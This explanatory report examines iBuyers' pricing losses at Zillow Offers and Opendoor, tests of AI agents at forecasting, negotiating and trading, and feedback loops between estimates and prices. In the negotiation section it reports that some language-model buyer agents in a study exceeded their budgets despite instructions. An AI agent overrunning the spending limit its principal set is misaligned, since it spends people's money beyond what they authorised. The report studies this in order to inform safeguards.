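|---|---|
| Market as it was in 2018 | About 5% |
| iBuyers cannot tell good homes from bad | Just above 1% |
| Purchases take 10 days longer to complete | Below 1% |
| Purchases take 90 days to complete | 0% |
| iBuyers rent out homes while selling them | About 14% |
| Ordinary listings sell in about 30 days instead of 90 | Close to 0% |
| iBuyers have perfect technology | At most 20% |

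An iBuyer therefore can't solve its problem by taking longer over each valuation. In the model, almost all its customers are impatient sellers, and ten extra days would lose most of them. Even with perfect technology, at least four in five sales still go through the ordinary market.

The hot-market result is the most relevant to what happened to Zillow. When a normal listing sells within a month, few owners of good homes will accept a discount to save two weeks. The owners who still accept are mostly hiding a problem with the house. In this version of the model, about 80% of the homes that iBuyers bought after a good signal needed repairs.

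The researchers also tested the model on the years when iBuyers first arrived, which they had not used to set its parameters. It correctly predicted that prices would rise and homes would sell faster, but it greatly underestimated both effects. It predicted that house prices would rise by 0.8% once iBuyers had 4.88% of sales, or about 0.16% for each percentage point of market share, compared with a measured 1.4%. (The researchers give the predicted figure as 1.6, which would be a close match, but this misplaces the decimal point.) The model also predicted that the share of homes selling within two weeks would rise by 0.14 percentage points, compared with a measured 1.57. The exact percentages in the table are therefore less reliable than the general pattern. According to Columbia Business School's description of a later version of the research, a valuation error just above 5% of a home's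 value can attract enough problem properties to make the iBuyers' market share collapse.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow started buying homes in 2018. The website that carries its Zestimates gave it a ready supply of owners who were thinking of selling.

The business lost money well before its final crisis. Zillow (2021) reported that its homes division lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020. In the same months of 2021, revenue from Zillow Offers rose 88% to $2.6 billion, and the division's loss more than doubled to $539 million. Most of that loss came in the third quarter, when Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

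The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gives a timeline of Zillow's exit from home buying. On 17 October, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new offers for the rest of the year, which the company blamed on a shortage of labour. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day, 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

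News reports give different figures for the third-quarter loss because they use different measures. All of the figures below come from Zillow's results.

| Measure, third quarter of 2021 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Write-down on homes for which Zillow had paid too much | $304 million |
| Homes division, before interest, tax and some other costs | $381 million |
| Homes division, before tax | $422 million |
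| Whole company, after tax | $328 million |

Zillow's net loss was smaller than its homes division's because its advertising business was profitable. Even without the write-down, the homes division would have lost about $118 million in the quarter.

After Zillow stopped making new offers, it still expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had agreed to buy but not yet bought. RISMedia (2021), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had 8,200 homes under contract. If the expected loss was spread over all of them, it came to around $31,000 per home.

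### Why Zillow overpaid

Zillow sold homes in the third quarter for about $387,000 each. If the 9,680 homes it bought cost about the same, it spent $3.7 billion on them, and the write-down was about 8% of that. An error of this size would wipe out the 5% spread that iBuyers had earned in earlier years.

For Zillow's loss to reach 8%, either its estimates were too high across the board or it was buying mainly the homes it had overvalued. Random errors on individual homes would have almost cancelled out. If those errors were independent, averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 10%, the typical overall error across 9,680 homes would be about 0.1%, or $4 million.

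Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". An iBuyer has to predict what a house will sell for several months after the offer, and a mistake about the direction of the market affects every house at once, however many it buys. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing research company Zonda, similarly argued that Covid had broken economists' models. But prices were still rising in most markets in 2021, so if this explanation is right, Zillow must have expected them to rise considerably faster than they did.

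Buchak and colleagues put more weight on adverse selection. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Their model predicts that in markets this fast, iBuyers will be left mainly with owners taking advantage of pricing mistakes.

But the hidden defects in that model are too small to account for Zillow's loss. The fitted repair cost is only $1,490 per home, so even if every home Zillow bought in the quarter had needed such a repair, the total would have been $14 million, less than 5% of the write-down. Selection could have caused much larger losses if Zillow's valuations contained larger errors. If those errors had the 10% standard deviation used earlier, Zillow offered its estimate of each home's value, and owners accepted only offers that were too high, the homes it bought would be overvalued by 8%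 on average, even if its estimates for all homes were right on average. Real owners are not that well informed, but the example shows that selection alone could produce a loss on this scale.

Sale prices of the homes that Zillow failed to buy would help to separate the two explanations. Homes whose owners refused an offer should also have sold for less than Zillow expected if its forecasts were too high for the whole market, but for more if the problem was selection. The totals in Zillow's results are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Both problems may have been present, because a company whose forecasts are too high in some neighbourhoods will buy the most houses there.

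Shortages of builders and other workers only partly explain Zillow's losses. Zillow said its homes division took in $1.2 billion in the quarter, instead of the $1.45 billion it had forecast, mainly because of limits on how many homes it could renovate and resell. Such delays raise holding costs and expose the owner to price changes for longer, but they don't explain why Zillow paid more for the homes than it expected to get back. They also make it harder to understand why Zillow bought more than three homes for every one it sold.

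Zillow had a reason to keep buying. It had told investors that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, according to a company statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. It later concluded that reaching this scale would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile. Rivals such as Opendoor and Offerpad faced the same market with similar tools. Buchak and colleagues note that other iBuyers appear to have bought less in late 2021 while Zillow continued to expand, but they don't speculate about why.

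The comparison suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow Offers to fail. Bad estimates caused the loss on each house, but Zillow bought so many houses before enough resales had tested those estimates that the losses became a reason to close the business. Zillow's results do not show who inside the company could change a computed offer, so they cannot be used to tell whether more human review would have helped.

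### Opendoor's second attempt

Opendoor outlasted Zillow Offers but has not become profitable. Its accumulated losses had reached $5.4 billion by June 2026, according to its second-quarter results, *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026).

Kaz Nejatian took over as Opendoor's chief executive during the third quarter of 2025, when the company was buying very few homes. He promised to buy and sell faster and more aggressively, and to move away from an "asset manager" mindset (Meenan, *Opendoor Floats Plan to 'Rebuild' During Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). The plan also relied on AI throughout the company to handle more homes without a matching rise in costs. When the first results under Nejatian showed a $90 million loss, interim finance chief Christy Schwartz attributed them to "the old Opendoor" (The Real Deal, *Opendoor dismisses third quarter loss, looks ahead to new era*, 2025).

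The table shows what happened next. Its third-quarter 2026 figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), and the rest come from Opendoor.

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Gross margin | On the market over 120 days | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | 8.2% | 36% | $29 million |
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 7.2% | 51% | $90 million |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 7.7% | 33% | $1,096 million |
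| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 10.0% | 10% | $173 million |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 9.7% | 9% | $162 million |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | 3.7% | 18% | $218 million |

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the homes, is a better guide than net loss to how well Opendoor priced its homes. The net losses include large expenses that have little to do with pricing. In the last quarter of 2025, $933 million of the loss came from retiring debt early. In the first half of 2026, share-based pay was $239 million, more than two-thirds of the net loss. Gross margin improved in early 2026 as the new management sold off old inventory, then fell sharply in the third quarter.

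Most of that fall came from a $53 million reduction in the value of homes that Opendoor still owned. Without it, the gross margin would have been about 8.9%. Opendoor had also recorded $34 million of such reductions in the first half of 2025 and $23 million in the first half of 2026, although 24/7 Wall St. treats the $53 million as a one-time charge. An iBuyer should expect these reductions whenever it turns out to have paid too much for homes.

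So far Opendoor's problem is much smaller than Zillow's was. Based on its purchases and sales, Opendoor held about 7,600 homes at the end of September 2026, so the adjustment came to about $7,000 per home, compared with about $31,000 for Zillow. Opendoor was also buying 1.8 homes for each one it sold, compared with Zillow's 3.2. Even so, Opendoor's stock of homes had grown to $2.57 billion, and the share on the market for more than 120 days had doubled in three months.

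Opendoor signed 6,908 contracts to buy homes in the second quarter of 2026 after spending only $5 million on marketing. In the second quarter of 2022, the last time it signed more than 6,000, it spent $81 million. Opendoor credits a better product, but owners also sign more readily when offers are too generous. The slower sales and lower valuations of the following quarter are consistent with that explanation. They could equally be the result of a weak housing market, which Opendoor had described in August as one of the most challenging in decades.

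Opendoor has tried to limit its exposure by reselling homes faster than it did in 2025 and by expanding Cash Now, More Later, a scheme in which the owner gets part of the money at once and more after the resale. The scheme puts less of Opendoor's capital at risk on each home. It should also reduce adverse selection, since an owner who knows that a house has hidden problems can expect a smaller second payment.

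Opendoor aimed to be in a position by the end of 2026 to earn a positive adjusted net income over the following twelve months. This measure leaves out items such as share-based pay. In August the company said it was on a clear path to the target, but by November management admitted that it was behind.

### How far people still check the offers

On Opendoor's results call in November 2025, management said that AI had greatly reduced human involvement and that the company was using it from home assessment through marketing to closing, according to a Chinese-language summary in StatementDog's *Opendoor Technologies Inc (OPEN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

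Opendoor's operations expenses fell from $8,400 for each home it bought in the second quarter of 2025 to $3,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying by the number of purchases gives a drop in the total from about $15 million to $13 million, even though the company bought two and a half times as many homes.

These figures don't measure how many offers a person reviews before they reach the owner, or how often that person changes the price. Opendoor could have saved the same amount by automating its paperwork and leaving its pricing checks alone, or by giving each price less scrutiny. The second would be riskier, because a person who visits a house or studies its photographs can notice unrecorded problems that lead to adverse selection. These checks would help less against a mistaken forecast for the whole market, because inspecting a single house can't reveal that error.

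## How well do AI agents value, negotiate and trade today?

Unlike the iBuyers' algorithms, which estimated what homes were worth, agents built on language models haggle with sellers and manage portfolios of shares. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, and agents can strike sensible deals over second-hand goods. But there is no clear evidence yet that agents can beat market prices.

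### Forecasts against people

Forecasting contests are a good public test of valuation. Anyone can compare a forecast probability with a market price and soon learn from the outcome which was closer. House valuations are harder to check because nobody ever observes a house's true value.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds a Cup each season with about fifty questions on events such as elections and wars. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer Cup, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Luck plays a large part in a contest with so few questions, so the result is stronger evidence that AI systems are among the top forecasters than that they are the best.

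Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But the average bot is much weaker than the best ones. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

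Most of the leading systems are specialised. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. One of Metaculus's own bots, which combined an older Claude model with a news search, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, but only 33rd of the 54 who answered most of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

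### Forecasts against prices

To make money, a forecaster has to beat the price, which already combines the opinions of many other forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half of its questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and most entrants see a recent market price before they answer. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison used human forecasts from 2024.

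*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared the same entrants with the market. Of 527 forecasters, almost all of them AI systems, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, though an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came close. Dominus describes the market price as the one the forecasters were shown, but the scores use the price ten days later, when the forecasts were due. The later price is harder to beat, and it is the right comparison for a trader, who has to buy at today's price. On the leaderboard, 75% of entries did no better than a program that simply repeated the older price.

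The benchmark's own baseline models depended heavily on the price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 50, and copying the price would have scored 70.9. An agent that mostly copies the price will rarely find a gap between its estimate and the price, and the gaps it does find may come from adjustments that made its forecast less accurate.

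A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still find profitable trades, however. Write *q* for the agent's probability, *m* for the market price and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. For any single question:

(*m* − *y*)² − (*q* − *y*)² = 2(*q* − *m*)(*y* − *m*) − (*q* − *m*)²

If the agent buys contracts in proportion to the gap *q* − *m*, its profit is (*q* − *m*)(*y* − *m*). Averaging over many questions and rearranging gives:

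share of the gap that is real = ½ + (Brier score of price − Brier score of agent) / (2 × average squared gap)

When the agent and the price are equally accurate, half of the gap between them is real, as it was for houses. Suppose the price has a Brier score of 0.077, roughly the market's score on ForecastBench, and the agent is slightly worse at 0.085. If the agent's estimates typically differ from the price by 10 cents, only 10% of the gap is real. Each contract earns an average of 1 cent before fees, which trading costs could easily absorb. If the agent's score were worse than 0.087, it would do better to bet against its own estimates.

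Market size also affects whether a model can beat the price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether models based on opinion polls could have made money on Kalshi, a US prediction market. None would have profited in the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. One model clearly beat the price in races for individual House districts, but those contracts were six days old and had attracted less than a thousandth of the money on Kalshi's election contracts, so a trader could have invested very little in them.

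Earnings forecasts show why the choice of opponent matters. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that an AI from the startup Samaya beat Wall Street's earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least this good would happen about once in 84,000 times. But companies tend to report slightly higher earnings than analysts predict, so a program that nudged every estimate upwards might also do well. Investors know about this tendency, and share prices may already allow for it.

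### Riskless trades in prediction markets

Agents can also profit in prediction markets without forecasting anything. On Polymarket, a blockchain-based market, a YES contract pays $1 if an event happens. If exactly one of three candidates must win, and one YES contract on each costs 97 cents in total, a trader who buys all three is certain to receive $1.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that traders made almost $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. The most profitable account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions, which suggests it was a bot. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied a stricter definition of arbitrage to the same year and found only $291,424.

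Most of the difference comes from what each group counted as one trade. Saguillo and colleagues grouped a user's purchases over a window that they put at about an hour. Prices can move a lot in that time, so someone who bought YES, waited, and bought NO after its price fell had made a successful bet rather than an arbitrage trade. Adding up only the pairs that cost less than $1 also leaves out traders who saw the second price rise instead. Gebele and colleagues required stronger evidence that the purchases belonged together, such as a conversion on the blockchain within about ten seconds of the purchases. This will have missed some slower arbitrage.

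Gebele and colleagues also excluded about $10.6 million that the earlier study had attributed to mismatched YES and NO prices on a single outcome. Polymarket keeps one order book for both, so an offer to buy YES at 40 cents automatically appears as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents. In a week of data with 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two sides, and they attribute all of them to glitches in the data feed.

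Some gaps last because Polymarket's conversion tool works in only one direction. Suppose that in the three-candidate race, NO on Ann costs 60 cents and NO on Ben costs 62 cents. Whoever wins, the two together pay as much as $1 in cash plus a YES contract on Cat. A trader can buy both for $1.22, convert them immediately, and sell the YES contract for 25 cents, making 3 cents. The trader who paid 97 cents for the three YES contracts can't use the tool and has to wait for the result. If that is a year away, the return is only about 3%. In spring 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 2,098 episodes of mispricing on the side without a conversion tool and 36 on the side with one.

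Competition has reduced the profits further. The median profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in early 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, and many conversions lost money.

Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for trades that combined two bets on the same basketball game. For example, a trader might bet on the favourite to win and on the underdog to win or lose by one point. At least one of these bets must pay $1, so buying both for less than $1 is riskless. They found 290 such opportunities in 173 games, with a median return of about 1% and a median duration of 16 seconds. In 77% of these opportunities, the trader could buy only 14.8 pairs on average, for a profit of about 15 cents.

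These trades reward speed and a detailed knowledge of the exchange's rules. An agent gains little here from being good at valuation.

### Negotiating a price

Negotiation can widen an existing gap, because each dollar off the price adds a dollar to the buyer's profit. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then posted listings and bargained on the company's Slack, each with $100 to spend. The employees could not intervene once trading started.

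Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one version, in which every agent used Opus, led to real exchanges. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants generally rated the deals as fair.

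With the other markets, the same items sold several times, so their prices could be compared. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold between the same two people for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. People who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got no measurable benefit once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

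People with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 was fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Someone who judges an agent by whether its deals feel fair may therefore keep a poor negotiator for a long time.

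One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Claude had judged his taste well from an interview of less than ten minutes, but it hadn't learned what he already owned. The snowboard may have been worth its price to someone else. An agent buying for someone's personal use needs to estimate what an item is worth to that person, which it can't learn from market data.

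The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat one another. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a more adversarial setting, in which nine models bargained over cars, electronics and homes in simulated sales of up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost.

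The choice of seller mattered much more than the choice of buyer. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was buying, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when it was selling. Project Deal found nearly equal advantages on the buying and selling sides. The sellers' private knowledge of costs may explain some of the difference, but the experiments also used different models and goods.

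Zhu and colleagues also found that buyer agents with larger budgets bargained less hard for the same products, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price, and that some agents exceeded their budgets. A principal willing to pay $290,000 for a house might do better to tell the agent the limit is $275,000 and have ordinary code enforce the true limit.

### Trading with real and simulated money

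The table combines several tests of trading agents. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, and later let them trade on Polymarket too. The crypto tests cover the two systems that Barton and colleagues studied. Jia and colleagues ran the single account that traded shares, and Wang (2026) replayed past share markets in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*.

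| Test | Money | Length | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Real | 57 days | 6 accounts | Losses of 16.0% to 30.8% |
| Polymarket | Real | About 4 weeks | 6 accounts | Average loss of 1.1% |
| Memecoins | Real | 21 days | 3,505 accounts | No edge in predicting price direction |
| Leveraged crypto | Mostly simulated | June to August 2026 | Many accounts | Overall loss, worse than the retail benchmark |
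| US shares, live prices | Simulated | March to August 2026 | 1 account | Gain of 34.5%, against 14.4% for the market |
| US shares, replayed | Simulated | Three periods of 10 to 12 months | 91 runs | No significant skill |

The Kalshi losses came from models that are now about a year old, and AI forecasting has improved a lot since then. Agents that did more research did no better. On Polymarket, where agents could choose from all the markets on the exchange, they lost much less, but over a shorter period. One xAI model won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket bets, but that doesn't show whether it made money without the prices it paid. A trader who buys contracts at 80 cents and wins 71.4% of the time loses an average of 8.6 cents per contract.

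Barton and colleagues found no sign that agents in either crypto system could predict which way prices would move. Options, whose value depends on the price of another asset, have been no easier for agents to trade. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents' typical returns were negative in every task.

Wang's test is the most useful for separating skill from a rising market. It covers the rise of 2026, the long fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Six small and mid-sized models from four companies chose from 56 large US shares every fifth trading day and paid realistic costs on each order. Wang then fitted this equation to each run's daily returns:

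return above cash = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + error

The β terms measure how much of the agent's return came from holding the market, or from favouring small companies, fast-growing ones or recent winners. Anyone can buy these exposures cheaply through a fund. Alpha (α) is the remaining return, where skill at picking shares should appear. An agent that kept 80% of its money in an index fund during the market's 12.1% rise in 2026 would have made nearly 10% with an alpha of about zero.

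None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. Holding the market and leaning towards these styles explained 78% of the median run's return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents' average rank was 54 out of 100, and an agent with no skill would average 50. The agents favoured companies with the most positive news, but news scores had almost no relationship with returns over the following five days. Two of the models earned just as much when Wang removed their headlines, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than any agent.

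Mispricing is harder to find in the largest US shares than in most other assets, and Wang did not test the strongest models. The agents did follow rules reliably. Given a rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, one agent cut its share in stocks by about 30 percentage points. An agent could therefore be useful to someone who already has a profitable strategy and wants it carried out.

### Why backtests mislead

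A backtest replays old prices and has an agent trade without showing it what came next. But a language model's training data can include reports of what happened. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For periods after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance. An agent's profit in a 2022 backtest might therefore come from memory, which won't help it trade in future markets.

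Hiding the company names and dates reduces this problem, and some benchmarks, such as StockBench, use only months after the models' training ended. Mistakes in the timing of news can still create a false profit. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines appeared after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices set before the news came out. When the backtest used the correct times and bought at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

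The list of shares can contain hindsight too. Wang's 56 companies are today's largest, and nobody in January 2020 could have known which companies those would be. Held in equal amounts, they gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, so an agent choosing at random from such a list would probably have beaten the market.

A ranking of trading agents that ignores trading costs can also put the wrong agent first, because costs affect some strategies more than others. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) tested twelve strategies on the same simulated prices under six sets of assumptions about how orders would be filled.

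Live tests such as LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena avoid leaking future information to the agents, because the agents trade before the outcomes are known. However, these tests can't be repeated. LiveTradeBench lasted 50 days, and nobody can run a newer model through those days under the same conditions.

### What a short profitable run leaves open

In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so rankings on a leaderboard with one run per model may be largely due to chance.

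Longer tests give more precise estimates of an agent's Sharpe ratio, which is its yearly return above cash divided by its volatility, but precision improves slowly. With *T* years of data, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3.9/√*T* wide. Wang measured a median width of 3.9 for runs of about a year, as the formula predicts. For a 50-day test, the interval would be about 8.8 wide, which is large given that a Sharpe ratio of 1 is good for a professional fund.

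A similar calculation shows how long an agent must trade before its advantage stands out from chance:

years needed ≈ (2 × volatility of the return relative to the market / yearly advantage)²

If an agent truly beats the market by 5 percentage points a year, and its return relative to the market has an annual volatility of 15%, it takes about 36 years of returns to distinguish its skill from luck at two standard errors. Jia and colleagues' account beat the market by 20 percentage points in under six months, but it chose shares partly by momentum. It could have achieved that result without any skill at valuation if recent winners kept rising during that period.

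Selection makes success stories even weaker evidence of skill. If 1,000 agents with no skill each had an even chance of beating the market in any quarter, about 31 would beat it five quarters in a row, and the owners of those 31 would have the most reason to publish their results.

An agent that makes many small, unrelated trades can provide evidence of an advantage sooner. Suppose it buys prediction contracts at around 50 cents, so that it gains or loses about 50 cents on each. Showing an average advantage of 5 cents per contract takes about 400 independent contracts, while the 1-cent advantage in the earlier example takes about 10,000.

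## What happens when estimates and prices feed each other?

An agent's purchases become data that can affect later estimates and prices, but most tests of forecasting skill assume the agent doesn't change the market price it predicts. If an agent pays $20,000 too much for a house, the sale enters the public record, a valuation model uses it as a comparable sale for the house next door, and the next buyer may overpay too.

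### Loop gain

The loop gain is the fraction of an error that returns after one full cycle from estimate to price and back. If the gain is *g*, a one-off error of *d* shrinks or grows to *d* × *g*ⁿ after *n* cycles. The table tracks an estimate that starts $10,000 too high.

| Loop gain | After 1 cycle | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $313 | $10 |
| 0.9 | $9,000 | $5,905 | $3,487 |
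| 1.0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | $16,105 | $25,937 |

A gain below one can still do harm if something adds the same error in every cycle. The total error then settles at *d*/(1 − *g*), where *d* is the error added per cycle and *g* is the gain. A model that adds $10,000 per cycle ends up $20,000 too high with a gain of 0.5, and $100,000 too high with a gain of 0.9.

### The $23 million book

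In spring 2011, a member of biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54. The two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the prices for over a week and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. So:

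loop gain = 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

Both prices rose by almost 27% a cycle. Bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day, and eight more cycles at this rate bring it to within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's rule then set its price at $134.97. If the spiral had started from prices like these, it would have run for about seven weeks before reaching its peak, without either seller noticing.

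Each rule made some sense alone. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup. But because profnath undercut bordeebook by only 0.17%, any markup larger than that would make prices grow. Neither rule accounted for what a reader would pay, and prices could rise without a sale. At the peak, an agent that used bordeebook's price as its estimate of the book's value would have rated profnath's copy as underpriced by about $5 million. A hard limit on the price in either program would have ended the spiral.

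### Zillow's estimates and the housing market

House prices depend less on estimates, because most buyers inspect the home and have a limited budget. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) measured how strongly Zillow's published estimates affect house prices. They collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021.

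Estimates and prices would move together even if nobody looked at the estimates, since both respond to the same features of a home. To isolate the influence of the estimates, Fu and colleagues used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019 as natural experiments. The updates abruptly changed the estimates for most homes, while buyers' tastes presumably stayed the same.

A 1% higher Zillow estimate before listing raised the listing price by 0.733%, or by 0.579% when the comparison covered only about a month on either side of each update. Zillow then revises its estimate in response to the listing. Among homes with the same listing price, a 1% higher revised estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. That result is based on only 1,059 sales, and other versions of the test gave 0.054% to 0.181%.

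Fu and colleagues put these responses into a simulation of 10,000 similar homes. When they made the estimates 20% too high on average in a single week, listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. A 20% jump in one week's sale prices faded in about 20 weeks.

The paper does not give a loop gain, which is the share of an error in one round of estimates that returns in the next. Its equations imply a gain of roughly 0.42 if listings and sales count equally in the next estimates, since listing prices carry back about 72% of an error and sale prices 11%. Even with this low gain, the error takes a year to disappear because overpriced homes sell slowly. In the simulation, a home listed under the inflated estimate has about a 2% chance of selling each week, down from 5.5%.

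The simulation does not let listing prices affect sale prices, although in the real data a 1% higher listing price went with a 0.939% higher sale price. If that whole relationship were causal, the loop gain would be about 0.76. A one-time error would still die out, but a recurring error would grow to about four times its original size, compared with less than twice in the simulation. The 0.76 figure is probably too high, because owners who ask for more often know something good about the house.

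For a test outside the simulation, Fu and colleagues looked at homes that were already listed when the US declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Relative to their listing prices, these homes sold for more than expected in some zip codes and for less in others. In the zip codes where they sold for more, listing prices were then 4.3% higher than in the others for homes listed in May and June, and 4.9% higher for homes listed in July and August. By November and December the difference was 2.3% and no longer statistically significant.

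This fits the simulation only loosely. Zillow's estimates for homes about to be listed still differed by 4.0% in the last two months of the year, down from 4.8% in May and June. The 4.0% figure is too imprecise to rule out either a difference of zero or no fading at all. Local shocks may also fade for reasons unrelated to Zillow.

In the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues suggested that people helped damp the feedback loop by trusting the estimate less when the market contradicted it. Zillow also tends to hide estimates that are far from the listing price. In a further simulation, hiding them made prices recover faster.

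### What averaging removes

Zillow may combine hundreds of comparable homes in one estimate. If a model gives 100 sales equal weight, a sale that was $30,000 too high raises the estimate by $300. That sale also affects the estimates of many other homes, so averaging spreads the error without removing it. Averaging helps mainly because other sales were too low, and independent errors mostly cancel.

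If each sale price has a typical error of *s*, and the errors of any two sales have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of an average of *n* sales is:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With 100 sales and an *s* of $20,000, this is $2,000 if the errors are independent. If *r* is 0.25, it is about $10,100, and more sales cannot bring it below $10,000. Fu and colleagues saw the same contrast in their simulations, where errors that averaged zero across homes had no significant effect on average prices. Averaging therefore protects against odd sales but does little to correct a mistake that many buyers share.

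### When agents do the buying

People give published estimates only limited weight. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, found that raising a home's Zestimate by $10,000 raised its expected sale price by about $1,500. They describe the sale price as a mixture:

sale price = (1 − *w*) × true value + *w* × estimate

Here *w* is the weight that buyers and sellers give to the estimate, about 15% in the data. If the next estimates are averages of these sale prices, the loop gain is the average *w* across all sales.

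An agent that uses a valuation model to decide what to pay gives the model's estimate far more weight than a person does. The table below shows calculated rather than measured results. It assumes that this weight, *w*, is 90% when an agent buys and 15% when a person does, and that all the agents use the same estimates.

| Share of homes bought by agents | Loop gain | Cycles until less than 10% of an error remains | Where a recurring $10,000 error settles |
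|---|---|---|---|
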